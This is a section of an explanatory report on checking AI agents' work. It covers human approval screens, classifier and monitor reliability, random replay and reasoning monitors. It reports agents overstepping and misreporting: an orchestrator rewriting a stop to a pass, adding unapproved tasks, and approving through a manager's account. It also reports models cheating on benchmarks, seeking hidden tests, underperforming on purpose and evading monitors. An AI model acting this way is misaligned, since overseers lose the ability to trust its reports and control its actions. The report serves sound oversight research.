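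Reviewers may also see more of the record than the public does. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read unredacted transcripts on its premises but allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in their public report. The limit protected trade secrets, and a shop could use the same arrangement to protect its customers. Hugging Face's logs were also sensitive because they contained stolen credentials. It first sent the material to commercial AI models, but their safety filters rejected the attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. This kept the credentials on its systems during that analysis.

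## Human approval, and agents that meet a criterion without doing the task

An insurer who reads the refund record can judge the $4,417 payment only after the money is gone. A person who had to approve the plan first could have stopped the payment if they had noticed the amount. How much a gate protects the shop depends on who applies the criterion and whether the agent can meet it without doing the task.

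### Who applies the criterion

| Who applies it | Independence from the agent's work | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code in the harness | High, if the agent cannot edit the code or the data it reads | Compares $4,417 with the price in the database |
| Another model | Partial, because it may make the same mistakes, and the agent's text can persuade it | Reads the plan and the order |
| The agent itself | Almost none | Rereads the number it has already misread |
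| A person | High, unless they see only the agent's description or are in a hurry | Sees "refund for order 4417" and clicks "approve" |

A second model's independence depends largely on what it reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent's commands may run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which can contain hostile instructions. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

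Hiding the tool results would leave a checker of the refund plan without the $38 price, so the harness would have to supply it separately.

### A workflow in which the agent runs its own checks

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* shows what can happen when the agent applies the criterion. Abdo and Brom examined nine pieces of work they had done with Claude Code in September and October 2026, including software, books and the paper itself. Their workflow has six stages: a decision record, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. Each of the first four produces a document that the user must approve in words before the next stage begins. A separate reviewer agent, which can read files but not change them, checks each document against a fixed list of defects.

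During execution, the main agent, called the orchestrator, gives each task to a new agent along with a list of the files it may change. At the start of a round, the orchestrator records the path, size and modification time of every file in the output folder. After each block of tasks, it makes a new record and compares the two. If a file that no task declared has changed, the round is supposed to stop. But this rule is only an instruction to the orchestrator, which runs the check, interprets the result and writes the log itself.

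The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a cloud-synchronisation program, three from the orchestrator acting at Abdo and Brom's request or with their authorisation, one from a verification command, and one from an agent carrying out a task. The check stopped the round in only four of the 11 cases. In another case, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The stop remained on record only because the script edited the wrong row. When Abdo and Brom read all the entries, they found more undeclared changes, which the orchestrator had recorded as clean.

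Approval given in words could also be misunderstood. The orchestrator once asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them, took an ambiguous reply as consent to replace them, and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer agent objected that nobody had approved these tasks, but the orchestrator edited them and sent them out within two minutes. The reviewer wasn't fully independent either, since 39 of the 81 recorded prompts to it included the orchestrator's commentary, such as claims to have fixed earlier problems.

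Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analysed the logs that it had written. They had no comparison without the controls, so they can't tell how many faults the controls prevented. Their evidence of weaknesses is more convincing because it counts against their own design. They propose letting ordinary software run the check and enforce the stop, but they haven't tested this. They cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which a loop reached 67 iterations when its limit of 30 was stated only in the prompt.

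### What a person should approve, and what they should see

People are slow and expensive checkers, so human approval belongs just before an action that is hard or impossible to reverse. The refund agent can read an order or draft a plan without approval, because the harness can discard the result, but it should need approval for an unusual payment. The approval should cover the exact amount and recipient, so that if either changes, the request goes back to the approver.

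The harness also has to make sure that a person gave the approval. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study by Manji at a financial technology company. For 71 of the 263 code changes in the study, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through a manager's account.

A request can look harmless on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the approver needs to know where the file's contents came from. The customer who received both a refund and a replacement is a similar case.

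Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
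| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from the extra information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are much rarer.

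The approval screen should take its facts from the tool call, because the agent's description may be wrong. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was describing one action and carrying out another. In one case the description gave a start date of 4 July, but the agent had selected 9 July. Showing the agent's description alongside the facts may not help. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a simulated approver that believed whatever the agent wrote. An accurate summary from the system protected this approver only when the agent's explanation was absent.

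For the refund, the screen could show that the agent is about to pay $4,417, that the customer paid $38, and that the shop can't reverse the refund.

### How approval becomes routine

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of human approval, run by Anthropic, which has a product to promote. In the test, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

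The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Some of the decline may also reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner. But Anthropic's data also suggest that habit plays a part, because real users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may reject plans more often because a plan gives them more to disagree with, but plans also interrupt them less often.

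Some users stop reviewing approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the request had shown a command but not its effect on the files. These reports can't show how often automatic approval causes damage, because they leave out users who had no trouble.

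When reviewers are inattentive, a review is worth its cost only if errors are more likely. By the earlier formula, a $5 review of the refund pays for itself when the probability of an error is above 0.11% if the reviewer catches every error, 0.84% if the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, and 2.3% if the reviewer catches 5%. The shop would do better to let code approve refunds that match the order and send only the exceptions to people.

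Giving people more time doesn't solve the problem. In the last of three 12-person studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants had about five minutes to decide whether an agent's finished answer was correct. They were right 73% of the time with an ordinary trace and 77% with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new display.

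In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers from a flowchart of the process and 65% from a checklist of requirements, although the tasks differed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks in the later display contributed to false confidence. A row of five passed stages could have the same effect on someone approving a refund.

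### How optimisation weakens a criterion

A criterion is a proxy for the purpose of a task. The shop wants the customer to receive an accurate message, but the criterion might require only that the message include an amount and an arrival date. An agent that doesn't know the date can pass by making one up.

Such passes are accidents if the agent isn't aiming at the criterion. They become more common if developers train the agent by rewarding every pass, because training reinforces whatever produced the pass, including invented dates. An agent that reads the reason for a rejection and tries again can also learn to satisfy the criterion's wording. This differs from the retry problem described earlier, where a noisy judge eventually accepts a bad output by chance.

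In the earlier five-gate example, where 95% of attempts were sound and each gate accepted 96% of those, 98.9% of accepted outputs were sound. If the agent learns to make faulty outputs that pass 90% of the time instead of 20%, the share falls to

0.95 × 0.96 / (0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 95.3%,

which is hardly better than having no gate. The pass rate rises at the same time, so the developer may think that the agent has improved.

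Models differ greatly in how often they do this. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. One of the researchers said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help.

METR (2026) found that this behaviour could determine the whole result of an evaluation. In June it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same type of harness.

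| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The first treatment, METR's standard one, underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The last measures the model's ability to pass by any means. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

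A developer who reports how many stages an agent passed faces the same choice on a smaller scale. The report should give the number of passes that broke the rules and the total with and without them.

### Four replies and their costs

One response is to keep some criteria hidden. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with simulated attacks, it showed Anthropic some successful attacks and withheld others, so Anthropic could not tune the classifier to those. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the new version caught about half of the hidden attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

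Hidden criteria can also reject sound work, as the undisclosed function name did in OpenAI's audit. If the agent gets a verdict after every attempt, it can work out the criteria by trial and error. The developer can prevent this by running the checks only once, at the end, but then the agent can't use the results to correct its work. The developer also has to keep the agent from accessing the criteria, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol try to obtain information about hidden tests.

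A developer can check outcomes as well as stages, for example by reading the payment service's records, which an agent can't change by writing a good plan. Like any check at the end of a run, this one happens after the money has moved and covers only what someone thought to specify.

Reviewing the whole sequence of actions helps catch steps that are harmful only in combination. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file and compares the combined effect of the actions with the user's restrictions. It flagged 107 of 120 scripted violations and 5 of 120 harmless cases. When the monitor could block actions, one small model caused unauthorised effects in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

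The monitor needs a complete record. With one, it caught 69 of the 80 multi-step violations. When some events were missing, it caught only 51, and blocking every unclear case reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 77%. Reviewing whole runs can also take a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all tool use by customers of its GPT-6 Astra model.

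Finally, an independent party can choose finished runs at random, replay them or continue them from a checkpoint, and apply its own criteria. It must choose the runs itself, and it needs its own criteria because the original criterion would pass the gamed runs again. If an agent has gamed the criterion in 100 runs and the party examines 2% of all runs, the chance that it examines at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The chance of examining a single bad refund is only 2%, so random replay is useful for detecting repeated gaming but of little use against a rare, expensive mistake.

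It also needs access to private records and freedom to publish what it finds. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

### When the criterion reads the agent's reasons

A judge can also read the reasoning that a model writes while it works. In the Hugging Face investigation, this reasoning revealed the agents' motives, but it is becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. In some tests, Astra deliberately underperformed without being detected, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

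For this control, Forkast reports 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra with reasoning of the same length. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also found in one test that just telling Astra about a monitor could make its reasoning disproportionately short.

OpenAI points out that most of the evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. OpenAI has also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. But a fall in detected misbehaviour is hard to interpret when monitoring has also become less reliable. METR had warned in June that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could be concerning, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

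Suppose 5% of runs are faulty, and the other runs never contain incriminating reasoning. If 90% of the faulty runs do contain it, a run with clean reasoning has only a 0.5% chance of being faulty. If only 10% of them do, the chance is 4.5%, so the judge has learned almost nothing from the clean reasoning. An admission of wrongdoing is good evidence in either case. A criterion can therefore let the judge fail a stage because of the agent's reasoning, but shouldn't let the judge pass one because the reasoning sounds good.

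Developers should also avoid rewarding the agent for reasoning that passes a check, since this teaches it to write reasons that look acceptable. METR considers OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning a good safety practice. This reasoning may be hard to replace as evidence. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, as saying that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now".

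The rule that compares $4,417 with $38 works regardless of what the agent writes. Deciding whether a customer's complaint counts as a defect takes judgement, so the judge or person deciding should read the customer's message and look at any photographs before reading the agent's account of them.
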